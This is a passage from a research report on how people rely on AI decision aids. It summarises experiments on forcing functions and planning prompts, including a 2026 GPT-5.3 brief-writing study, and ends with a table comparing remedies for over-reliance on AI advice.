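When the aid was wrong, people accepted its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forcing function. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a forcing function also accepted somewhat less of the correct advice. Calculated from the averages, their accuracy when the aid was right was about 67 percent, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Acceptance fell more for wrong advice than for correct advice, so people probably became a little better at telling the two apart as well as more sceptical. They still chose the aid's wrong answers far more often than people with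 no aid, who never saw its suggestions.

People rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing function. People who trusted and liked their system more also tended to do worse on questions it got wrong, so designers who choose the most popular version may choose one whose errors users are more likely to miss. Forcing functions helped people find the right ingredient, whether or not they enjoy thinking hard. On the measure that also required finding the best replacement, forcing functions significantly helped only those who enjoy thinking hard.

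If people answer before they see the advice, an organisation also gets their independent judgement, which it could use in a procedure like Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker.

Newer experiments, such as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), have applied forcing functions to AI-generated plans. Other prompts make people think before the AI has produced anything. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, October 2026), 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half had to specify its message, readers and purpose, then choose how to break down the work.

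These people scored slightly higher on the first brief, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They also scored 0.07 points higher on the second brief, which everyone wrote without the prompts. Another language model graded the briefs, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings of a sample.

People with the prompts spent an average of 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for the others. They also reported a higher mental workload and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their briefs were better. Employers might therefore find it hard to persuade staff to keep using such prompts. Both groups spent about the same time on the second brief, so some of the extra time on the first may have gone into learning to give clearer instructions.

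Kewenig and colleagues tested whether people could direct an AI better, not whether they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Someone who asks an AI for the right brief may still miss a false claim in it.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Judgement it targets | Best evidence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Case at hand | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Moved people towards or away from the aid; no better discrimination | Slower decisions and more rejected good advice when confidence was low |
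| Display of the aid's calculations | Case at hand | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Better discrimination, plus more agreement | Needs an aid whose errors are visible in its calculations |
| Separate assessments | Case at hand | Mishra and colleagues | More agreement with correct and wrong advice | Fewer of the aid's errors caught |
| Written explanations | Case at hand | Mishra and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues | Mostly more agreement on car prices; possibly better discrimination on logic questions | Can raise confidence without raising accuracy |
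| Background facts | Case at hand | Srivastava and colleagues | Less agreement with wrong advice | More effort and mental demand |
| Warnings about misplaced trust | The aid's ability | *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* | No better use of advice | Extra messages to read |
| Feedback on each decision | Own ability and the aid's | Wiczorek and Meyer | More following of alarms; better results only with the better alarm | Someone must know the right answers |
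| Feedback on one's own thinking | Own ability | *Designing Against Deskilling* | No significant improvement in self-assessment | Time spent on feedback |
| Forcing functions | Case at hand | *To Trust or to Think* | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted; overall accuracy about the same | System seems more complex; some good advice lost |
| Planning prompts | What to ask the AI for | Kewenig and colleagues | Slightly better briefs; discrimination not tested | About 11 more minutes on the first brief; AI seems less helpful |
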